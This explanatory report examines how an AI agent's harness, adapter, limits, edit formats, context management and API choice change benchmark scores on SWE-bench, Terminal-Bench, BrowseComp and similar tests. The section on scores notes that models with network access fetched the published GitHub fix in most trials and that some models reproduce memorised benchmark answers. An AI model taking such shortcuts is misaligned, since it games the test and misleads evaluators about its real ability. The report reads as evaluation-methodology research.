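# How the choice of harness changes the reported scores of AI agents

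## What is an agent harness, and what does an agent's score measure?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or keep a record of what it did a minute ago. The software, called a harness or sometimes a scaffold, gives the model instructions, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results, manages the record of the session and ends the session. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩ of a model M and a harness H. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides its own coding product the same way, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

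Developers and independent testers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check on each result. The score depends on both the model and the harness, and partly on the system that ran the test, but it usually appears as a single percentage beside the model's name.

### One repair task from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark often used in harness research, consists of 500 software problems that human programmers have already solved. Each began as an "issue", a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub. One comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and is about a login function that queries the database even when no username is given.

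A separate program, the evaluation runner, starts a container (a sealed-off Linux environment) with Django's code as it stood before the fix, then launches the harness and gives it the text of the issue. The harness builds the first prompt from a system prompt with standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may use, and the issue.

The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to do something, such as search the code for the login function. The harness runs the search and adds both the request and its output to the conversation history. It then calls the model again with the whole history, because the model retains nothing from the first call. The next three replies might contain tool calls to open the file, to insert a line that returns early when the username or password is missing, and to run Django's existing tests, in turn.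 Each model call is one step. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents how that independent research group runs the benchmark, points out that the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, since every step sends all the earlier ones again.

In Claude Code, the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope, according to its documentation, ends its loop when the model prints a fixed marker line followed by its finished patch. A limit can also end the session early. Anthropic gives the example of a small repair that takes three rounds of tool calls. The model runs the failing tests in the first, reads two files in the second, and edits one and tests again in the third. A cap of two rounds would stop the same model before the edit.

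Afterwards the runner collects the patch, meaning the changed lines of code, and grades it with tests that the model never saw. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and must still pass, which checks whether the patch broke anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, so an almost correct patch scores zero.

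### Trials, runs and pass rates

"Harness" can also mean the grading software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness". In AISBench's *SWEbench User Guide*, mini-SWE-agent writes the patches and "the SWE-bench harness" counts how many of them work. From here on, "harness" means the agent's software. The evaluation runner is the software that hands out tasks, starts containers and grades results. The adapter is the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, passing in the task and collecting the result.

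A configuration is one model in one harness version, with fixed settings and limits. The definition includes the version because popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to a count cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of seven models in three harnesses. A trial is one attempt by a configuration at one task. A run is one trial on every task, and its pass rate is the share of tasks solved. A rerun repeats a run with nothing changed.

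Liu and Han report a first run and two reruns of Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had rated hardest. The runs solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks, giving pass rates of 80.0%, 82.2% and 80.0%. The largest gap, 2.2 percentage points ("points" for short), is a difference of one task solved.

Two runs can have the same pass rate but disagree on many individual tasks. The flip rate measures this disagreement as the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. If three of the 45 tasks pass only in the first run and three others pass only in the second, the pass rate doesn't change, but the flip rate is 6/45, or 13%.

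### Three harnesses side by side

Harnesses vary widely in how much they put between the model and the task. mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, has a core of about 100 lines of Python, according to its project page, PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent*. Its only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line, so the model has to write a shell command to read or change a file. Every command runs as a separate process, and every step adds to the history.

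Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode also offer bash, but they add typed file tools, which have named fields for the model to fill in. OpenCode's editing tool, described in *Tools*, takes a file path, the old text and the new text. By default, the old text must match exactly one place in the file, so an ambiguous edit fails instead of changing the wrong line.

Harnesses also differ in how they handle long sessions. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. When the history nears that limit, Claude Code and OpenCode shorten or summarize it, which is called compaction. mini-SWE-agent trims any single long output but never compacts the history, so a session that outgrows the window stops.

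| Harness | Tools | Fixed text per call | When the history grows long |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | bash only | about 0.8 thousand tokens | no compaction; the trial ends at the context limit |
| OpenCode | bash and typed file tools | about 7.0 thousand tokens | drops older tool output and compacts |
| Claude Code | bash and typed file tools | about 16.6 thousand tokens | compacts |

The fixed text is the system prompt plus the tool descriptions. Liu and Han measured its size with the model GLM-5.3-Flash by subtracting the length of the issue from the length of the first call. Over a hundred steps, this text adds up to about 1.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in Claude Code and 80 thousand in mini-SWE-agent, although providers charge less for text they have just processed. The harness with the least fixed text can still use the most tokens overall. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash,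 mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

### What produces a score

An agent's score depends on the model, the harness, the adapter, the computing environment, the API provider, the grader, chance, and the limits on steps, time and tokens.

An agent's score can depend on the limits set on each attempt and the environment it runs in, though readers rarely see either. Epoch AI allows each attempt 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million of repeated text, then forces the model to submit whatever it has. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports experiments that varied only the computing resources of each container and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. The pass rate was 6 points higher with no cap on resources than with strict enforcement. Network access can invalidate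 a result. In Liu and Han's early runs, the containers could reach the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 trials. Liu and Han discarded those results and cut the connection.

The API provider is the company whose servers run the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested several open models through different providers. Some providers returned empty or cut-off replies, and some enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. A runner can record such a reply as a failure even though the model could have solved the task.

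Grading errors also affect the score. OpenAI found that the tests for one SWE-bench Verified task import a function by a name that isn't in the issue, so many valid solutions fail. Chance affects the score too, because a model samples its output. The same prompt can lead to a different first command and, fifty steps later, a different patch.

This report is about the harness, but the other causes of score differences matter because each can be mistaken for a harness effect or hide one. For example, two harnesses with different scores may also have been run with different adapters, time limits or servers.

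### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks supply most of the evidence:

- SWE-bench Verified: 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each checked by three human reviewers.
- SWE-bench Pro: longer and harder repair tasks of the same general form, from a wider range of projects and programming languages.
- Terminal-Bench: technical jobs at the command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model.
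- GAIA: questions for a general assistant that call for web search, file reading and several steps of reasoning, with short answers that a program can check.
- tau-bench: customer-service conversations in settings such as retail and air travel, with a second model in the role of the customer.
- CORE-Bench: reproducing the results of published scientific papers from their code and data.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it, for two reasons. The first was flawed tasks. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of those 138. The second was contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the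 human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. For example, given the Django login task's identifier and a fragment of the issue, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote out the early return. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement.

Both faults hurt comparisons between models more than comparisons between harnesses. If the model stays the same, it has memorized the same fixes under either harness, and both harnesses face the same unfair tests. Harness studies such as Liu and Han's can therefore reasonably keep using the benchmark, but it is less able to detect differences between harnesses, because a task whose fix the model has memorized, or one that almost no correct patch can pass, shows little of that difference.

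### Three readings of a score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. Reported scores for a single model differ between harnesses by a fraction of a point to nearly 48 points, so it matters which of three things a reader takes a score to mean.

An agent's score may be meant to describe the model. The harness is then a measuring instrument, and every model should run in the same one, H*, so that the comparison is between values of B(M, H*). The SWE-bench team's original leaderboard ranked whole systems. To compare language models, the team added a "Bash Only" leaderboard that runs each one in mini-SWE-agent. If the gain from one harness over another depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction, the common harness may suit some models better than others,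 and the ranking holds only under H*.

A score may instead describe the model-harness system, B(M, H) for one named pair. Customers get this whole system, often with the model in its native harness, which the model's developer builds for it. Zhang and colleagues argue that only this reading is well defined for current scores, because the number is a property of the whole agent. It is enough for a buyer choosing between two products, but a researcher who wants to credit the difference to the better model needs more evidence.

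Finally, people read a score as the best the model can do, which is the maximum of B(M, H) over all possible harnesses. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to assess frontier capability, and a standard harness to compare models. Nobody can test every harness, so a measured score is only a lower bound on the maximum, leaving aside luck and contamination. That bound can rise when someone writes a better harness for the same model.

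## Which parts of a harness decide whether a task is solved?

A harness can turn a failure into a success without improving the model's understanding of the problem, mostly by removing obstacles. For example, its file tool might accept an edit that another would have rejected, or it might let the model keep working until it finds the fix in a session that would otherwise have run out of context. The same parts can also cause failures, such as when a limit stops the model one step before it finishes.

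Finished products differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell from comparing two of them which part mattered. Experiments that change one part at a time are more useful. The broadest of these, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), built a small harness and varied its planning, tools and context management (how it keeps the conversation history within the context window). It tested the harness on SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters). In the standard setup, the smallest Nemotron solved 25% of the SWE-bench tasks and the largest 66%, so the study covers weak and strong models from one family, but no frontier model. Each of the 176 settings ran only once, so gaps of two or three points could be chance.

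### Prompt and reasoning format

The prompt gives the model instructions on how to work, and the reasoning format sets what each reply must contain. The customer-service benchmark tau-bench has four formats, which the tester chooses between with the "agent strategy" setting. Under "tool-calling" the model uses its provider's built-in format for tool calls, and "few-shot" adds example conversations. Under "act" the model writes each action as plain text, and under "react" it writes short reasoning before the action. Text formats can also cause failures because the harness has to find the action in the reply and may misread it.

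Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o under all four strategies and changed nothing else. The same model's average reward, which runs from 0 to 1, differed by up to 0.267 between strategies. Each combination had 15 tasks with one trial per task, so a gap of 0.267 amounts to 4 tasks. It is also the largest gap among three models and four strategies, and the largest of many noisy gaps tends to overstate the real one. None of the differences was statistically significant. The strategy setting could matter a good deal, but this test was too small to show whether it does.

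A tester can also switch off thinking, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Liu and Han tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on their 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, running each task twice with thinking and twice without in each harness. In mini-SWE-agent, the model solved 28 of 90 trials with thinking and 18 of 90 without. In Claude Code and OpenCode, the pass rate barely changed. Without thinking, the model took more steps in those two harnesses and slightly fewer in mini-SWE-agent, so the extra steps may have replaced some of the lost reasoning. This is a single comparison on 45 tasks, but it suggests that thinking can raise the pass rate by 11 percentage points in one harness and barely change it in another.

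Planning is a more elaborate kind of prompt. In the harness that Fan and colleagues built, the system prompt contains an instruction to plan. The model writes and updates the plan with a special tool, and the harness attaches the current version to every later call. The table gives pass rates with and without planning, and with only bash versus the full set of tools.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: planning off → on | SWE-bench Verified: bash only → full tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1: bash only → full tools |
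|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | 10.2% → 25.2% | 3.4% → 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | 42.4% → 44.0% | 23.6% → 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | 69.4% → 65.8% | 50.6% → 44.9% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | 45.4% → 68.6% | 43.8% → 37.1% |

Planning nearly doubled the weakest model's score and had no measurable effect on the others' scores. Session records show that planning kept the weakest model, a 30B model, working longer. Without a plan, it typically stopped after 5 turns, and 69% of its SWE-bench trials ended before it had edited any file. With a plan, it typically continued for 40 turns, and only 28% of the trials ended without an edit. The two strongest models already worked long enough without a plan, so planning mainly reduced their repeated checking after the edit, which lowered the cost per SWE-bench task by about 30%.

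### Tools

The tool comparison in the table shows a similar pattern for the weaker model. Given only bash, the 30B model kept calling file tools from its training that this harness did not have. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only trials ended after such calls. The 550B model did slightly better with bash alone and needed 24 to 32% fewer calls, since it could combine several operations in one command.

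Whether a model needs file tools depends on the kind of work as well as on its ability. With only bash, Mistral-Medium-3.5 scored 23 points lower on SWE-bench Verified than with the full set of tools, but almost 7 points higher on Terminal-Bench, although that gain was not significant. It edited no files in a third of its bash-only SWE-bench trials, compared with about 1% with the full set. When it had every tool, it used bash for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench and 40% on SWE-bench. The comparison changes more than the list of tools, because the file tools in this harness also block edits to files the model hasn't read and report syntax errors after each edit.

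Removing either the file-editing tools or the shell may barely change how many tasks a frontier model solves. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hard tasks, and it solved 36, 35 and 35 in three unmodified runs. It solved 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, and 34 without the shell. Either was enough for the model to edit the code.

### File-edit formats

Common editing formats differ in how the model specifies where a change goes. With search-and-replace, the model quotes the old text and supplies the new. With a patch, or diff, it writes the changed lines with some unchanged lines around them. Other formats have the model give line numbers or rewrite the whole file.

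*SWE-Edit* (2026) reports that search-and-replace is efficient but easily broken by a wrong space, while rewriting the whole file is more reliable for large changes but inefficient for long files. Search-and-replace can also edit the wrong place when text is repeated. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) applied 97 edits that were correct by construction, and 11 failed under search-and-replace because the quoted text occurred more than once and the tool changed the first match. If a tool rejects ambiguous edits, as OpenCode's does by default, the model gets a message it can act on instead of a silent error.

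*Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files when the code had moved by one line. Search-and-replace edits and patches never did so under normal matching, and failed with an error when they could not find the right place. Silent corruption is worse because it can make the model fail the task, while an error uses up a step.

The best-known experiment on edit formats is Can Bölük's *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026). Bölük, a security researcher who maintains an open-source harness, designed a format called hashline. When the model reads a file, each line comes with its number and a two- or three-character code computed from its content. To change a line, the model gives its number and code instead of quoting the old text. If the line has changed since the model read it, the code no longer matches and the tool rejects the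 edit.

Bölük compared hashline with search-and-replace and with the patch format of OpenAI's Codex, using 16 models (one more than the title says) and 180 tasks with three runs each. Each task used a file from React, a library for building web pages, with one small bug added, such as a flipped condition or a missing early return. Patch was the worst format for nearly every model, and hashline matched or beat search-and-replace for most. Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% to 68.3%.

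The edit tool did cause that jump, but the jump reflects the patch format's weakness more than hashline's strength. The 6.7% comes from a format that OpenAI designed for its own models. Other models often couldn't produce it, and 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed to apply. Hashline's gain over the better existing formats was far smaller. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashline, 5 points above its score with the best alternative.

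The tasks also maximize the edit tool's effect on the score. The prompt names the file and describes the bug, so the model has little to do except make the edit. A SWE-bench task may take a hundred steps, most of them spent finding the cause and testing the fix, and a model whose edit fails can try again or use the shell. Even in Bölük's test, some of the harm from failed edits was extra tokens rather than unsolved tasks. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer tokens with hashline because it no longer kept retrying failed edits. Bölük also graded results against the original file, so a different but correct repair could fail, and the format being tested was Bölük's own.

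Other evidence suggests that the choice of edit format makes only a small difference once a model can handle the formats. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found that whole-file rewriting and search-and-replace performed about equally well. With unified diffs, the standard patch format, models solved slightly fewer tasks within two attempts than with search-and-replace (52.4% against 55.6% in one comparison and 64.0% against 65.8% in another).

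Developers have responded by matching the edit format to the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, finds that most agents have settled on editing files by replacing exact strings. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined eleven systems, reports that the coding tool Aider has 13 formats and picks one based on the model, while OpenCode gives GPT models a patch tool and other models a search-and-replace tool.

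Harnesses differ in how strictly their edit tools match text. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine ways of matching in turn, starting with the exact text and then ignoring differences in spacing, indentation and special characters, so a nearly correct edit can succeed without another call to the model. Mistral's coding tool switched from approximate to exact matching between April and July 2026. Looser matching lets more edits succeed but risks changing the wrong place, although *Look Before You Leap* puts that risk at only about 2%.

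### Context management in coding tasks

When the conversation history fills the context window, a harness can end the trial, shorten or delete old tool results, or have the model summarize the session so far.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a very small context window of 20,480 tokens. In the control condition, the harness kept the full history and stopped the trial when it no longer fit. In the other condition, the harness began shortening old tool results once the window was half full. It left the four newest results whole and kept only the beginning and end of older ones, cutting more from the oldest. The model solved 72 tasks with shortening and 43 without it. Thirty-four tasks were solved only with shortening, and five only without it.

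The 20,480-token context window explains much of this. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions, at 16.6 thousand tokens, would fill four-fifths of it before the model read any code. In one trial Lewis describes, a single tool result was 26,684 characters long, roughly a third of the window, before the harness cut it to 512. Trials averaged about 19 turns in the control condition and 39 with shortening. Many control trials ended while the model was still reading, before it had tried to fix anything, so the control mostly measures how much a model can do before it is forced to stop early.

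The gap closed as the window grew. At 43,008 tokens the model solved 76 tasks without shortening and 87 with it, and at 262,144 tokens it solved 102 and 101. The condition with shortening also included a detector for repeated or stalled work and some safeguards against bad commands, so shortening may not account for the whole gain. But the detector and safeguards were also active in the largest window and produced no extra solved tasks there, so the gain more likely came from having more room in the window. Three other models also solved more tasks at the smallest window, with Devstral going from 22 to 53, Nemotron from 16 to 25 and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54. Lewis ran each condition once per task.

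Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with context windows closer to normal size. The table shows how many points their four context-management methods added on average over a harness that stops when the window is full.

| Context window | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 points | 7.5 points |
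| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |

Over the same range, the share of SWE-bench trials without context management that overflowed the context window fell from 79% to 9%. A small window without management hurt strong models the most. At 32,000 tokens without management, the 550B Nemotron solved 6.4% of SWE-bench tasks, fewer than the 30B model's 9.4%. With management, the 550B model averaged about 55%, against 22% for the 30B model.

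Having some method for handling old results mattered much more than which method it was. Deleting them, summarizing them and combining the two gave similar pass rates, and the combination was usually cheapest. Another method stored deleted results and gave the model a tool to retrieve them, but models rarely used the tool. This method beat plain deletion in 15 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in three.

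An overflow also matters only if the model would otherwise have solved the task. With Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han saw 11 of 45 mini-SWE-agent trials overflow a 131,000-token context window. Claude Code and OpenCode solved only 3 of those 11 tasks between them, so the model would have failed most of them anyway.

### Context management in web research

In web research, by contrast, managing the context helps even when the window is far from full. The standard test is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran 100 of its questions five times with each of seven methods. Without context management, Qwen3.5-397B answered 35.0% correctly and GLM-4.7 answered 33.8%. Every method raised both scores. Qwen3.5 did best, at 54.0%, with a method that gave parts of the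 search to sub-agents that returned only summaries. GLM-4.7 did best, at 49.0%, with one that summarized the history whenever it reached 32,000 tokens.

Both models stopped too early, before filling their context windows of 256,000 and about 200,000 tokens. In 53.4% of Qwen3.5's unmanaged trials, the model either said it could not find the answer or gave a wrong answer while expressing doubt, and the average trial used only 22 tool calls. Such endings became more common as failed searches accumulated in the history. Telling the model to continue reduced their share only to 53.0%. Summarizing the history, which removed most of the record of failed searches, reduced it to 2.4% and raised the average number of tool calls to 58.

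The gain thus comes largely from more searching, which costs more. With summaries, 38% of Qwen3.5's trials also reached another limit, the cap of 100 turns, without giving an answer.

Several developers use a simpler method called discard-all, which deletes the whole record of tool calls when the history reaches a set length and lets the model start again from the question. *AgentSwing* (2026) explains why throwing away work can help. An unmanaged trial that fills its window simply counts as a failure, while a reset gives the model another attempt, and answers given from a shorter history are more often right. Three reports give results both with and without context management, and the gains range from 9 to 14 points:

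- *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), on a search agent for medical questions, reports that discard-all added 10.6 points on the English BrowseComp, for a score of 57.6%, and 9.6 points on the Chinese version.
- *CORE* (2026) reports a rise from 70.8% to 80.1% on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test in which every model searches the same fixed collection of documents.
- *GLM-5* (2026) reports 62.0% on BrowseComp without context management and 75.9% with it. Accuracy had dropped substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens, so the harness keeps recent tool results, deletes older ones and restarts when the total grows too long.

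Developers manage context in different ways. The harness in *Jais 3* (2026) clears old tool calls at 95,000 tokens. *Jais 3* also cautions that its BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable, because the harness differs between models. This caution is justified, since context management can raise a score by 10 points.

### Limits on steps, time, tokens and response length

A limit changes a score only when it ends a trial that would have succeeded. For example, the fixed text in the prompt takes up 16.6 thousand tokens per call in Claude Code and 0.8 thousand in mini-SWE-agent, so over 100 calls Claude Code uses about 1.6 million more input tokens for this text. If the trial has no limit on tokens or money, the extra tokens make it more expensive but don't change the result.

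Suppose a tester allows 3 million input tokens per trial. If the fixed text is F tokens and each step adds g tokens to the history, then n steps send nF + gn(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. Liu and Han measured growth of about 650 tokens per step for GLM-5.3-Flash in mini-SWE-agent. If we use that figure for both harnesses and ignore the issue text and any compaction, the limit allows 95 steps with the small prompt and 74 with the large one. A task that takes 85 steps would then be solved only in the harness with the small prompt, even though the model made the same decisions in both. Under Epoch AI's allowance of 20 million repeated tokens, the model would finish the task in either harness.

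A money limit works differently because vendors charge less for repeated text. According to Liu and Han, the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of the normal input price for repeated text, and the vendor of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges 3.3%. At those rates, 1.6 million repeated tokens cost as much as about 450 thousand new ones with GLM-5.3-Flash and about 50 thousand with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

It also matters which tokens the limit counts. In Liu and Han's study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 82.7%, 82.7% and 82.9% of 445 SWE-bench tasks in three harnesses. Liu and Han then counted as failed any finished trial that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens. The scores fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, a gap of about 20 points between the first and last. The model wrote the most text in mini-SWE-agent, so that harness came last even though it had the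 smallest prompt. No trial ran under this limit, and a harness that warned the model about the budget might do better.

Raising the time limit can have little effect on how many tasks are solved. Liu and Han first gave OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B 5,760 seconds per task on the hard tasks, and 12 trials in two runs hit the limit. When they raised the limit to 36,000 seconds, no trial timed out, but the number solved rose only from 31 to 32 of 89.

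A limit on the length of one reply can end a trial while the model is still reasoning, as it did for OpenCode with that same model. It can also make a task impossible. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues built a data-collection benchmark in which the model has to write out every record it finds. One task required 750 rows, more than fits in a single submission, and every model that tried it scored near the bottom of the scale. They dropped the task because it measured the output limit.

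### Retries after errors

When a command fails, a harness can repeat it, show the error to the model, or stop. The effect of this choice depends on whether the model would have recovered by itself.

In the data-collection benchmark of Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, the original harness did work that the weaker models could not do. An agent has to fetch many pages of records from a service that sometimes fails, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the rest. In the original harness, fixed code did all of this, including the retries, and all seven models submitted identical data on the task tested, scoring 1.000 on accuracy. When the models had to make these decisions themselves, four still scored 1.000, but GPT-4o dropped to 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B dropped to zero.

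The differences came from the other parts of handling a fault, not from the decision to retry. In an intermediate version, the model decided only whether to retry or skip after a fault, and no model chose to skip in 120 trials. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes asked for page 0 of a list that has no page 0. Over 30 repeats, it solved the task in all 14 cases where it tried a different page number and failed in all 16 where it didn't. A harness that corrected the page number would have made up for a model that kept repeating this mistake.

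Many harnesses check for that kind of loop. Fan and colleagues' harness sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the trial after eight identical failures. Lewis's harness prompts the model to try something else. Neither study measured the effect of the reminder alone, because Fan and colleagues never turned it off and Lewis tested it only together with other changes.

After recovering from an error, the model also has to return to the task. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness. Each combination ran once, but a gap of 39 points over 274 tasks is too large to be luck. Comparing pairs of the model's trials showed that it sometimes chose the wrong tool, and that it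 did not always go back to the task after getting a tool working again.

### The stopping rule

The way a harness ends a trial can determine whether a task is solved. In Claude Code, a reply without a tool call ends the loop, so a model that describes its next step without taking it ends its own trial. Other harnesses require an explicit submission, and a model can fail by never making one. GPT-4o-mini scored zero in the data-collection test for this reason. In related trials, Llama-3.3-70B collected most of the records and then submitted an empty list. Both models had received full marks with the original harness, which assembled and submitted the data automatically.

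A harness can also prevent the opposite mistake of working until the limit and never answering. Shortly before the model runs out of turns, the harness in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reminds it to answer. The report doesn't give a score without the reminder. The reminder is very unlikely to lower scores on a benchmark like BrowseComp, where a missing answer and a wrong answer both score zero. Xia and colleagues got no answer in 38% of trials, which suggests that the reminder could help quite often.

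In repair tasks with a large context window, though, most failed trials end because the model treats the task as finished. In Liu and Han's study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Claude Code failed 135 of 445 SWE-bench tasks. Only two of those trials reached a limit. In the other 133, the model stopped on its own and left code that failed the tests, so it would not have used more context, time or steps.

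## When is a low score a fault in the setup?

A low score sometimes comes from a fault in how the harness, model, benchmark and computer are connected. Trials then fail on tasks that the same model in the same harness could have solved. In the pass rate, these failures look the same as wrong answers.

*Mingbird* (2026), which compares a new harness for small open models with existing ones, gives several examples. One existing harness, agent-mini, lost its connection to the model in eight model-task combinations, all of which its runner recorded as completed. With a 35-billion-parameter model, agent-mini scored zero on 14 of 18 tasks, after a median of 27 seconds. Agent-mini looks much worse than the new harness on scores alone, but the session records show that it quit without doing the work, so *Mingbird* does not treat that comparison as a harness effect.

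Faults that occur before the agent's first step are the easiest to recognize. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, examined 746 failed trials and found that 141 had no steps because the harness or the environment had crashed first. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, counts such trials as errors rather than failures. Its errors occurred when the terminal session did not open, the container took too long to start, or the harness's software would not install on the task's version of Linux. Installation errors affect some harnesses more than others. Terminus-2, the simple harness that comes with Terminal-Bench, needs only a working shell in the container, while other harnesses have to install their own tools.

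*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on maintaining servers and networks, repeats any trial that fails before the agent starts and gives the failed one no score. Once the agent starts, every failure counts, including those caused by damage the agent does to its own environment, because otherwise an agent could get a second attempt by breaking the machine. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't exclude setup faults that appear later, such as a lost connection to the model halfway through a task.

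### Patches that the runner could not apply

An adapter can also lose correct work after the agent has finished. OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant that normally ends a job by messaging its user, but the SWE-bench runner reads only a patch. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw to the runner in two ways, using the same model, GLM 5.1, and the same 350 repair tasks in eight programming languages.

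The minimal adapter sent the issue to OpenClaw and asked the model to write the patch as text in its last reply. With the full adapter, the model edited the files themselves, and the runner produced the patch by comparing the edited files with the originals. The pass rate was 19.1% with the minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

For 69.1% of the tasks, the runner could not apply the minimal adapter's patch, so it never tested the repair. A patch can be unusable because of a small mistake in its line numbers or unchanged lines, or a missing line break at the end. With the full adapter, fewer than 1.5% of patches failed this way.

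The minimal adapter solved about 62% of the remaining tasks, which is not far below the full adapter's score. Those tasks may have been easier than average, since a short patch is easier to write correctly. The patch format probably explains most of the 54-point gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the full adapter also had a more detailed prompt and removed stray files from the patch. When a patch fails to apply, the session record can still look normal, with the model finding the bug and describing a sensible repair. The error appears only in the grader's log.

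Zheng and colleagues then used full adapters to compare five harnesses with two models. The largest gap between harnesses was 12.5 points with GLM 5.1 and 27.4 points with Qwen 3.6-flash. Each combination ran only once, so differences of a few points in the table could be chance:

| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4% | 66.0% |
| Hermes Agent | 71.1% | 62.6% |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% | 58.3% |
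| GenericAgent | 63.1% | 38.6% |
| nanobot | 60.9% | 47.4% |

Each harness had one hour per task and almost the same prompt. The runner extracted every patch in the same way, so hand-written patches can't explain these gaps. But some of the Hermes and nanobot runs used a different API provider from the default, and the list of settings gives a high reasoning level only for Hermes. Either difference could explain part of the gap between two harnesses in this table.

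### Lost reasoning and unreliable providers

A harness calls the model through an API, and the wrong API can remove part of the history. The model retains nothing between calls, so it receives the reasoning behind its earlier tool calls only if the next request includes it. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, whose format many other providers also offer, drops this reasoning. The model then receives every command and result but not the plan behind them, and has to work out the plan again. OpenAI's newer Responses API keeps the reasoning.

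MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI developer, tested its M2 model with the earlier reasoning kept and with it dropped:

| Benchmark | Reasoning dropped | Reasoning kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau²-bench (successor to tau-bench) | 64 | 87 | 23 points |
| BrowseComp | 31.4 | 44.0 | 12.6 points |
| GAIA | 67.9 | 75.7 | 7.8 points |
| xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.2 | 69.4 | 2.2 points |

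Epoch AI cites the 23 points as an extreme case of how much the choice of API can change a score. The effect on repair tasks is much smaller. OpenAI reports a similar gain of 3% on SWE-bench from using the Responses API with the same prompt and setup. The effect may be smaller because the edited files and test results preserve much of the agent's progress even when its reasoning is gone. Both companies were recommending the APIs that gave the higher scores, but the explanation is plausible and the two SWE-bench results are close.

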